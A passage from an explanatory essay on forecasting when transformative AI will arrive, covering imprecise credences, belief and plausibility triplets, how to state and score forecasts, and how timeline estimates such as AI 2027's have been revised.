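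If she has already accepted Bet A, accepting Bet B guarantees her $5, while refusing it leaves her with A alone, which could be worth −$5 on average, so she accepts B. If she has refused A, accepting B could be worth −$7.50 on average and refusing it is worth zero, so she refuses. She can foresee these choices when she decides about A. Accepting A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so she accepts both bets. Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his argument does not apply to this rule.

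However, he adds that the rule sometimes makes people pay to avoid information. Suppose, for example, that someone is offered a bet on White's coin that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before she looks at the coin, the chance of heads is 50% and the bet is worth $2.50. After she looks, her credence in heads ranges from 0% to 100%, so the worst average is −$10 and she refuses the bet. If she knows this beforehand, she should be willing to pay up to $2.50 not to look.

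Maximin also has the strange consequence that a government can accept one option and refuse another, even though the two are worth the same at any single probability. The government in our example can pay $30 million for preparations that avoid a $100 million loss. If its range is 15% to 55%, doing nothing loses $55 million on average in the worst case, which is worse than a certain cost of $30 million, so it pays for the preparations. If it is then offered an investment that costs another $30 million and returns $100 million if transformative AI arrives by 2036, it refuses, because at 15% the investment loses $15 million on average.

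A defender of the rule could say that the government is right to treat the preparations and the investment differently, because the preparations protect it from something it can't estimate, while the investment exposes it to that same thing. That seems reasonable for a cautious government. It is much less clear that everyone has to be so cautious, and someone who isn't would need a different rule.

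Other philosophers reply that an account of belief can be right without supplying a rule for action. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele point out that if Elga's argument worked, it would also show that people can rank any goods, even two very different careers, since someone who can't rank her options can also make a series of choices that leaves her worse off. This is a good defence of ranges as descriptions of what people believe. But most people who ask about 2036 want to know what to do, and if they have a range but no agreed decision rule, they still have to work that out, which is the hardest part.

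### Belief and Plausibility

Evidence theory doesn't require the weight for a claim and the weight against it to add up to 100%. Lohn's 2026 brief, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends it for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe.

Lohn starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The strength of the evidence for rolling a star, which he calls Belief, is 1/6, because you know of one star. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against. Two faces are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If someone asked for a probability, you might say 1/3, since a third of the faces you have seen have stars. Lohn writes this state of knowledge as a triplet: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die it is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

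He thinks two forecasters can give the same probability while knowing very different amounts. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 25% chance might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], so that she has all the information she needs and it mostly counts against catastrophe. Or she might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], so that she knows almost nothing and the little she knows favours survival by three to one. The plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second, which could matter a great deal to a policymaker.

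Both triplets come out as 25% because Lohn divides the certainty that the event will happen by the total of the two certainties, leaving ignorance out. That amounts to assuming that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the evidence she has. He adds in a footnote that, from a Bayesian point of view, ignorance works like a prior of 50%. But if she takes that literally and splits her 0.996 of ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the probability of catastrophe is 49.9% (0.001 + 0.498).

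| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability if ignorance splits equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25.05% |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% | 49.95% |

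Neither conversion is clearly right. An equal split relies on the principle of indifference and has all its problems. Lohn's formula avoids that principle but becomes very unstable when someone knows little. If the forecaster in the third row found slightly more evidence for catastrophe, enough to raise 0.001 to 0.003, her probability would jump from 25% to 50%.

Lohn uses the last two rows to show that the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could have the same Belief in catastrophe even though their probabilities differ 250-fold. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. With an equal split, the gap shrinks to a factor of two, so its size depends heavily on the conversion. But nobody asked the participants for triplets, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that the two groups did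 differ in Belief.

### Combining two experts

The theory also has rules for combining people's evidence. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The combined result depends first on what they think about the remaining 85% and 80%.

If the rest of each expert's weight represents ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so its Plausibility is 100%. The weight on both experts' evidence being missing is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68, so Belief in catastrophe is the remaining 32%.

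If the rest of each expert's weight is evidence against catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. The weight on their agreeing that it will happen is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the weight on their agreeing that it won't is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the remaining weights to sum to 1, so Belief is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 3% but raises Plausibility to 32%.

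An analyst can also decide that the experts are only 30% reliable and treat 70% of each assessment as ignorance.

| What the 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignorance | either | 32% | 100% |
| evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
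| evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Bayes' rule also gives 4.2% for two people with separate evidence and a shared prior of 50%. With a shared prior of 10%, the same two reports would combine to 28%. Someone who uses Dempster's rule to avoid choosing a prior is therefore in effect using a prior of 50%, at least when the experts admit no ignorance. All these calculations assume that the experts' evidence is independent. If they have read the same articles, Lohn would use a type of geometric averaging, which gives the two 30%-reliable experts a combined Belief of 5.2%.

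Dempster's rule can also go badly wrong when experts disagree strongly. Suppose one is 99% certain that transformative AI will arrive by 2030, another is 99% certain that it will never arrive, and each puts the last 1% on 2031–2036. They agree only on 2031–2036, which gets a combined weight of 0.0001 (1% times 1%). Dempster's rule discards the conflicting weight and rescales the rest, so the combined Belief in 2031–2036 is 100%, although both experts thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule would put nearly all the weight on ignorance, which seems much more sensible here.

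Lohn concedes that the rules can produce strange results and that no rule is always best. He also admits that strength of evidence is as hard to estimate as probability, and that people may be worse at estimating it because they have had less practice. Citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, he warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability. They are for the die, since at least one face and at most four have stars, but they may not be when conflicting evidence is combined. According to Lohn, even Pearl thinks the theory offers a rich language for describing evidence.

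Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against an outcome. This seems to be the most useful part of the approach, because the questions are easy to ask and the answers would show whether a 25% comes from knowledge or from a lack of it. Calculating with the answers is riskier, because the result depends on how ignorance is converted into a probability. Suppose the official with $30 million to spend gives transformative AI by 2036 the triplet [0.15, 0.45, 0.4], for belief, disbelief and ignorance. Belief is 15% and Plausibility is 55%, the same range as before. Lohn's formula gives a probability of 25%, so she should keep the money, but splitting her ignorance equally between the two outcomes gives 35%, so she should spend it.

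## Stating the uncertainty and acting on it

A forecast that gives only a year, such as 2038, is of little use to an official with $30 million to spend on preparations. She needs to know how likely transformative AI is by the end of 2036, what evidence supports that probability, and how much it might change in the next year.

### More than a median

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, to show how much a single date leaves out. Kokotajlo is forecasting when AI will be able to match the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. The year he thinks most likely (the mode) is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms.

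| Expert-level AI arrives | Kokotajlo's credence |
|---|---|
| in the current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| in the next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| in the term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| later | 24% |

The third term ends three weeks after the end of 2036, so Kokotajlo's forecast for the end of 2036 is about 76%. This forecast is for expert-level AI, which could come before or after the pace of science doubles.

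Ord's own forecast is closer to the question about 2036. It is about AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance that such AI will arrive within five years. A straight line from 20% in early 2031 to 50% in 2038 gives about 45% by the end of 2036.

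An 80% interval for when advanced AI will arrive doesn't determine the probability that it arrives by a particular date within the interval. Suppose a forecaster reports only a 10% chance of arrival within 3 years and a 90% chance within 100. If she spreads the 80% between those dates evenly over the years, her probability of arrival within 10 years is about 16%. If she spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale, that probability is about 37%. She should therefore also state her probability of arrival by any date that matters to someone's decision.

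Ord thinks most people who heard only Kokotajlo's median, then four years away, would expect advanced AI in three to five years. He would rather policymakers concluded that forecasters have no idea whether it will arrive next year or six presidential terms from now. He admits that this understates how informative the forecast is, since it gives a 63% probability to the first two terms.

He recommends a broad distribution to nearly everyone, for two reasons. Well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that hardly any of them see things more clearly than she does. Many of them also have broad forecasts. In a 2023 summary of leading estimates by Epoch AI, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. But the advice to be broad doesn't determine where the distribution should be centred. Kokotajlo's forecast and Ord's are both broad, and they differ by about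 30 percentage points for 2036.

### Resilience

A forecaster can also say how resilient her probability is, meaning how little she expects new evidence to change it. Gregory Lewis, a physician who has written about communicating forecasts, recommends this instead of rounding. Someone who thinks a famine in South Sudan is 12% likely may say "about 10%" to avoid sounding falsely exact, but anyone who uses the 10% to estimate the value of preventing famine gets an answer that is a sixth too low. Lewis would have her say 12% and add that another five hours of work would probably move her estimate by about six points. She could also say what she thinks a better forecaster would estimate, such as a 95% chance that the median superforecaster would give between 0% and 45%.

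The evidence from forecasting tournaments partly supports Lewis. When researchers rounded everyone's answers into seven bins, even mediocre forecasters scored worse. Rounding to the nearest 10% detectably worsened only superforecasters' scores, though Lewis thinks it also harms the others by an amount too small to detect. One of his critics worries that people will take "12%" as a sign of expertise whatever the forecaster says next. For transformative AI, the vague threshold already leaves a forecast for 2036 imprecise by about 12 percentage points, so the last digit gives a reader almost no information, though keeping it in a calculation does no harm.

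Resilience is about how much a forecaster's credence might change, because she can't expect it to move in a particular direction. Her present credence has to equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI by 2036 a 35% chance and is waiting for METR's next study of an AI company. She might expect to move to 50% if AI's help with research has grown and to 20% if it hasn't, and think the two outcomes equally likely. Another forecaster, also at 35%, might expect to move to 37% or 33%. Their probabilities are the same today, but the second forecaster's is much more resilient.

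A forecast can have a wide interval and still be resilient. For a radioactive atom with a half-life of ten years, the 80% interval for the time until it decays runs from about 1.5 to 33 years, and studying the atom for longer will not narrow it. Forecasts for AI, by contrast, are wide partly because people don't know things they could find out.

Past revisions give some idea of how resilient such forecasts are. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the changes in its members' views. In 2021 Eli Lifland roughly shared Karnofsky's view that transformative AI had a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. In July 2022 he raised his estimate to about 20%, after AI did much better on mathematics tests than he had expected. By January 2026 his median for AGI was the start of 2035, which put his probability for 2036 above 50%.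 The definition changed a little, but a rise of about 40 points in five years suggests that the 10% was not resilient. A forecaster who now expects to move by only two or three points should explain why her estimate is so much more stable.

### Three kinds of confidence

American intelligence agencies have long asked analysts to state their confidence as well as a probability, without making clear what confidence means. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) divide confidence into how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how much the estimate would change in response to new information.

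A judgement is more reliable the less it depends on what the analyst believed before she looked at the case. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance may have a rigorous study showing a tied race, or she may know nothing about the election. For AI, we can test reliability by changing the prior. Evidence that is ten times more likely if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't would raise priors of 2.6% and 12% to 21% and 58%, so the prior would still matter a lot. If the evidence were a thousand times more likely, the results would be 96% and 99%, and people who started with different priors would nearly agree.

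The range of reasonable opinion is the set of probabilities that someone could defend on the same evidence. For 2036 it covers at least 15% to 55%. Responsiveness, the opposite of Lewis's resilience, is how much new information would move an estimate.

Confidence can matter even when the probability is high. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush that al-Kibar, a site in Syria, was clearly part of a weapons programme. But he could say so only with low confidence, because his analysts couldn't find the other facilities that such a programme needs. Bush's policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike.

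Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether people can use these distinctions. In a survey experiment with national security professionals, each kind of confidence affected how they judged a high-stakes decision. In another, untrained people recruited online could tell the three kinds apart when they made political forecasts. So it seems reasonable to ask AI forecasters for the same information. One might answer, "I put the probability at 35% by the end of 2036. The trend is measured up to week-long tasks, and the rest is my judgement. Informed people give estimates from 15% to 55%, and I expect METR's next study to move mine by about 15 points."

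### Acting now or waiting

President Obama faced such a range in spring 2011, when his advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from 30% to 95%. He complained that the discussion confused him more instead of making him more certain, and concluded that the odds were about 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that someone choosing between actions can always reduce a range to a single number. If one urn gives a 40% chance of a prize and another gives 80%, and nobody can tell them apart, the chance of winning is 60%. Defenders of imprecise credences would object that the evidence may not support weighting the two urns equally.

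They want analysts to give one probability and an estimate of how far it might shift, because the second number helps a leader decide whether to act or gather more intelligence. For the official, at 35%, spending $30 million now is slightly better than risking a $100 million loss, which would cost $35 million on average. She might instead be able to wait for METR's study. If it will move her estimate to either 50% or 20%, she will spend the money in the first case but not the second, and her average cost will fall from $30 million to $25 million. If it will only move her estimate to 37% or 33%, she will spend the money either way, so she gains nothing by waiting.

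Waiting usually has drawbacks too. If the preparations cost $45 million after the study comes out, the average loss from waiting is $32.5 million, so she should spend now even though her probability is not resilient. Ord expects much of the uncertainty about AI to last until the technology is nearly here, when only blunt responses will be left.

### How people read AI 2027

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when he and his co-authors began writing AI 2027. By the time they published it in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and because changing it would be annoying. One member of the team has since argued that it is fair to build a scenario around the modal year if it falls roughly between the 15th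 and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it.

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a confident prediction. When Kokotajlo gave a later date, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied that its members had never been confident of 2027. It added that several newspapers had compared the old modal year with the output of its new model, which by default used Lifland's inputs rather than Kokotajlo's. *The Washington Post* had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median, which gives a delay of about three and a half years, but his median had moved by about two and a half years and his mode by about one. The project conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

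In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team chose what it thought most likely for the main points, such as the timing and the government's role, but then had to add many details it knew were unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals. Ord expects some people to dismiss the authors once 2027 passes without incident. That would be a mistake if they ignored how close events had come. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the world is moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. At that pace, the events it sets at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029.

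The paper did state its uncertainty, but far more people see a year in a title than read a footnote. A range of years in the title would have been harder to misread, though it would probably have attracted less attention.

### What "I am very uncertain" supports

Great uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive doesn't make every probability 50%. Someone who gives 50% each to arrival by 2030, by 2036 and by 2100 is claiming that there is no chance of arrival between 2031 and 2100, which someone who was really unsure of the date would not claim.

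Uncertainty also doesn't justify planning only for the credible date one likes best. Ord compares a minister who does this to a mayor whose experts say a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts find that credible too. Planning only for 2045 ignores the chance that AI comes sooner, and planning only for 2028 ignores the larger chance that it comes later.

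A very uncertain forecaster can still be wrong, because even a wide distribution assigns a probability to expert-level AI arriving in the next few years. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that it arrives before January 2029. Suppose another forecaster gives 5%, and a reader finds the two equally credible. If it arrives by then, she should give Kokotajlo an 85% chance of being the better guide. If it doesn't, she should give the other forecaster a 57% chance, so its absence would be only mild evidence against Kokotajlo.

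### Restrictions and the burden of proof

Friedman and Zeckhauser's distinctions give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants restrictions. Many people think it is wrong for a government to cause harm based on a belief that lacks concrete evidence, which is also why courts don't let juries convict on hearsay. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor judge that forecasts of extinction from AI have neither a sound basis in evidence nor a narrow range of reasonable opinion.

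The two list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as the kind of person who goes into AI research. They mention in a footnote that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate it. They find these less persuasive and leave them out because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions. If people demanded restrictions on the basis of low estimates, the two say they would examine those estimates just as hard.

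That rule about who has to give reasons is consistent, but it can't show that the risk is low. If nobody can estimate the risk, a confident "negligible" has no more support than a confident 10%. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay and also noticed a gap in its advice to governments. The essay recommends policies that suit a range of risks and help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

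Officials need probabilities even for policies that impose no restrictions. In *War and Chance*, Friedman argues that subjective probabilities in foreign policy are useful and sometimes logically necessary for a sound choice. Spending the $30 million on preparations restricts nobody's freedom, but the official still has to judge whether the chance of needing them is above 30%. It seems reasonable to demand reliable evidence before a ban and to accept a rougher estimate for spending like this.

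### Decision thresholds

A rough estimate may be all that a decision needs. If a measure costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, it is worth paying for when the probability of the loss is above 1/20, or 5%. More generally,

threshold = cost ÷ (loss × share of the loss averted).

The table applies this to three ranges of probability.

| Measure | Threshold | Range of 2–4% | Range of 10–40% | Range of 2–30% |
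|---|---|---|---|---|
| costs 1, averts the whole loss | 5% | don't pay | pay | unsettled |
| costs 1, averts a quarter of the loss | 20% | don't pay | unsettled | unsettled |
| costs 0.3, averts the whole loss | 1.5% | pay | pay | pay |

For the measure in the top row, whether the probability is 10% or 40% makes no difference to the decision, even if experts disagree about it. If the range is 2–30%, evidence that lowers the upper end to 20% doesn't help either. The official needs evidence about whether the probability is above or below 5%, or a cheaper measure. If she can get neither and treats the whole range as equally plausible, Friedman and Zeckhauser's method gives 16%, which is above 5%, so she pays for the measure.

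A small probability of powerful AI can be enough to justify preparing for it. A forecaster writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rejected Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, giving it only about a 6% chance. The same forecaster thinks society is massively underpreparing for the risks of such systems. These views are consistent, because a measure that averts a loss 20 times its cost is worth taking at any probability above 5%.

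The share of the loss that an action would avert is often harder to estimate than the probability. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how likely the event is with a certain investment and how likely it is without it.

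### Planning for several futures

Ord wants governments to hedge by putting more effort into preparing for transformative AI to arrive early than the probability alone would justify, because the world will be least ready then. He is less sure that people who already work on AI safety should shift further in this direction, since many of them may already be betting on early dates rather than hedging. If transformative AI comes in 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and plans built around today's politicians may be useless.

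Slow projects would then have time to produce results. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. A 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first leaves the book with 80% of its expected value. If it would otherwise do twice as much good as a project with immediate results, he should write it, because its expected value is still 1.6 times as high (2 × 0.8). On Kokotajlo's forecast, the book has about an even chance of coming too late, which makes the two projects roughly equal.

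One critic accepts most of Ord's argument but thinks most people in the field should still concentrate on early arrival, because it is riskier, fewer people will have worked on it, and a world like today's is easier to plan for. If an hour of work does five times as much good in early futures, and those have a total probability of 20%, they contribute 0.2 × 5 = 1, while the later ones contribute 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The critic also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early. The factor of five is invented, though, and with a factor of three the early futures would contribute only 0.6, less than the later ones.

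In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say they are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030. They therefore favour safety measures that developers could quickly add to today's methods of building AI, even though some slower approaches might offer stronger guarantees. If AI progress stalls, they lose little by this choice because the danger shrinks too. If a different kind of AI replaces today's, they would have to rethink the plan.

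One can also look for measures that do fairly well whenever AI arrives. The next table compares three options using invented payoffs. The broad forecast gives a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, 25% in 2031–2036 and 55% later, roughly as Ord does. The early forecast gives 50%, 26% and 24% for the same periods, roughly as Kokotajlo does for expert-level AI.

| Option | By the end of 2030 | 2031–2036 | Later | Average, broad forecast | Average, early forecast |
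|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 100 | 20 | −20 | 14 | 50 |
| Staff who can test AI systems | 50 | 40 | 10 | 26 | 38 |
| New research field | −10 | 20 | 50 | 31 | 12 |

Hiring the staff has the second-best average under both forecasts, while each of the other options comes last under one of them. An official who can't choose between the forecasts might well prefer hiring the staff, and a funder with enough money could put some into each option.

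Sarma and colleagues advise governments to start with investments of this kind, such as technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. They treat forecasts as a source of scenarios to prepare for, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. A government still needs probabilities, because it can't prepare for every scenario and has to decide how much to spend on each. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that the serious consequences of being unprepared could be used to defend almost any precaution, and that badly designed rules can favour large companies and discourage research.

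One recommendation is to decide in advance what evidence would prompt a review of policies that make sense only on some timelines. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before companies release them. Help for workers can wait until AI affects jobs, although the laws and funds behind that help take years to set up. Suggested triggers for a review include AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

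They warn against making the response automatic, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy, and because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. But a trigger without a plan is easy to ignore. If the newest models can do a week's work and that length doubles every 3.6 months, models will be able to do four weeks' work in about seven months. That leaves an agency that adopts the software trigger little time to decide what it would do.

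## Judging a forecast before the outcome is known

Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and another gives it 55%. Waiting ten years for the outcome would only partly settle which forecaster to trust. If a reader trusts them equally today and transformative AI arrives in time, Bayes' rule gives the 55% forecaster a weight of 79%. If it doesn't arrive, the 15% forecaster gets 65%. In the meantime, she can check whether each forecast is coherent and whether the reasons support it, then watch how its near-term predictions turn out and how the forecaster revises it.

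### Coherence

A forecast is coherent if its probabilities add up to 100%, as they do in the table of four futures, and if the probability of arrival never falls as the deadline moves later. Someone who gives 45% to arrival by 2036 and 60% to no arrival by then should be willing to pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if arrival happens by 2036 and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets would cost her $1.05 and together always pay $1, so she would lose 5 cents either way.

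The probability that something will happen by a given date should rise as the date gets later, and published forecasts mostly pass this test. In August Brendan Halstead, one of the AI 2027 team's modellers, forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive. This means AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His median in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was January 2029, and his 90th percentile was January 2050. According to AI Futures Project, he also gave 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, so his probabilities rise with the date.

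Incoherence is easier to miss when forecasts rest on different assumptions. Until August, the project's supplementary notes implied that its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown of AI, but some members were assuming there would be none. All its forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who wants a forecast for the real world has to account for a possible slowdown. Suppose she accepts Halstead's 80% chance of an automated coder by 2035 if there is no slowdown, and thinks the chance would be 40% if there is one. If she gives a slowdown a 30% chance, her overall probability should be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%, or 68%.

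Coherence doesn't rule out much, since a forecaster can give transformative AI by 2036 either a 1% or a 99% chance and still be coherent.

### Reasons a reader can rebuild

Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that odds on the Kentucky Derby need no justification, because people are free to ignore them. But a government that acts on a forecast needs reasons for it, and only the forecaster can provide them. A reader can test a forecast by trying to derive the same probability from what the forecaster has published.

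A reader can easily check the simplest model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo estimates that AI gives engineers at AI companies a coding speed-up of 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028. A reader who doubts the starting speed-up can try 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure. The excess then needs 8.9 doublings, which moves the date to spring 2030.

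A reader can check only part of METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the assessment that AI alone is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. METR attributes 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI, and adding that share to 1 gives the same figure. But a reader can't derive the 80% from the redacted assessment, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

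An estimate that anyone can reproduce may still be wrong. In August Kokotajlo estimated when an automated coder would arrive from METR's time horizons, from coding speed-ups and from AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave nearly the same answer, which he took as some reason for more confidence, but he had chosen the inputs for all three himself. AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set some of his own inputs.

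### Near-term predictions and how to score them

Most views about 2036 imply something about the next year or two, and people can score those predictions soon. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

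| Forecast for a milestone | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 | −1.90 | −0.16 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | minus infinity | 0 |

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 60% expects a Brier score of 0.24 if she reports it (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) and 0.33 if she exaggerates to 90%, where lower is better. If an event happens, the Brier penalty for having given it 0% is barely larger than for having given it 1%, but the logarithmic penalty for 0% is infinite, so no number of later successes can make up for it.

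Suppose the top two rows of the table are a fast and a slow view of AI, and a reader gives each half her credence. If the milestone happens, the weight of the fast view becomes

0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 80%,

and the slow view is left with 20%. If it doesn't happen, the fast view falls to 32%. The logarithmic score carries the same information, since the gap of 1.39 between the two views' scores is the logarithm of 4, the factor by which the milestone favours the fast view. This is slightly more than the arrival of transformative AI by 2036 would favour a forecast of 55% over one of 15%.

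Suppose the probability of transformative AI by 2036 is 70% under the fast view and 15% under the slow view. A reader who gives the two views equal weight starts at 42.5%. Her forecast rises to 59% if the milestone happens and falls to about 33% if it doesn't, assuming the milestone affects her forecast only by changing how much weight she gives each view.

People also have to agree on whether the milestone has happened. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when its models improve twice as fast as they did in any sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic recently told investors that it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's assessment that it already has. She works at METR but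 took no part in the assessment, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with either answer. A reader who is 70% sure that a milestone has happened should only partly update her forecast. In the example, she would give the fast view a probability of 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 32%, or about 66%.

A result that every view made very unlikely may mean that the right view isn't on the list. Lifland and colleagues report that less than three months before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. If we treat that chance as 4% and a slower view had given 0.4%, the result would raise the odds of Kokotajlo's view against the slower one tenfold. But if a reader had kept 5% for some third view that gave the result an even chance, and had split the rest equally between the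 other two, the third view would afterwards have about 54%, Kokotajlo's 41% and the slower one 4%.

### Revisions

Since a forecaster can't expect new evidence to move her probability in a particular direction, a long run of small changes in the same direction suggests that she should have made a larger change at the start.

Good forecasts should rise sharply in only a limited share of cases. Suppose someone starts at 10%. If her forecasts are good, the event happens in half of the cases in which she later reaches 50%. It happens in only 10% of all cases, so she should reach 50% at most one time in five. Lifland went from a little over 10% to more than 50% in about five years. A rise that large is unlikely enough to suggest that the first number may have been too low, but it is far from proof. Many other forecasters have made similar revisions, but they were mostly watching the same AI systems,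 so their revisions are closer to one surprise than to dozens.

A forecaster's median date can drift even if she has made no mistake. Suppose she thinks transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already arrived, and an even chance of arriving within ten years. In 2026 her median is 2036, and it moves a year later with every year that passes without transformative AI. After the first such year, her probability that it arrives by the end of 2036 falls from 50% to 46%. This fall balances the small chance that it would have arrived in that year and raised her probability to 100%. The check for drift therefore works properly only on the probability of a fixed event.

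As time passes without AGI, the median forecast for its arrival tends to move later, so it takes news to move it earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, AGI's expected arrival on Metaculus has moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even on questions that also require robotics. A shift that large is consistent with good forecasting if the median moved in a few jumps after unexpectedly strong models, because the crowd was then reacting to news. But if the median moved earlier steadily, month after month, the next step was predictable and the crowd should already have taken it.

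Members of the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts later during 2025. Kokotajlo then moved his median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August. After METR's assessment, he and his co-authors all came to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down. A company with such an AI would do better relying on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

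thezvi argues that anyone who makes a major update because of METR's assessment had probably made a mistake earlier. That seems too strict as a general rule, because something a forecaster correctly gives a 4% chance should still happen one time in 25. The criticism is fairer when the news was already public. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR published, so forecasters who didn't update at all until November were late.

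### The record so far

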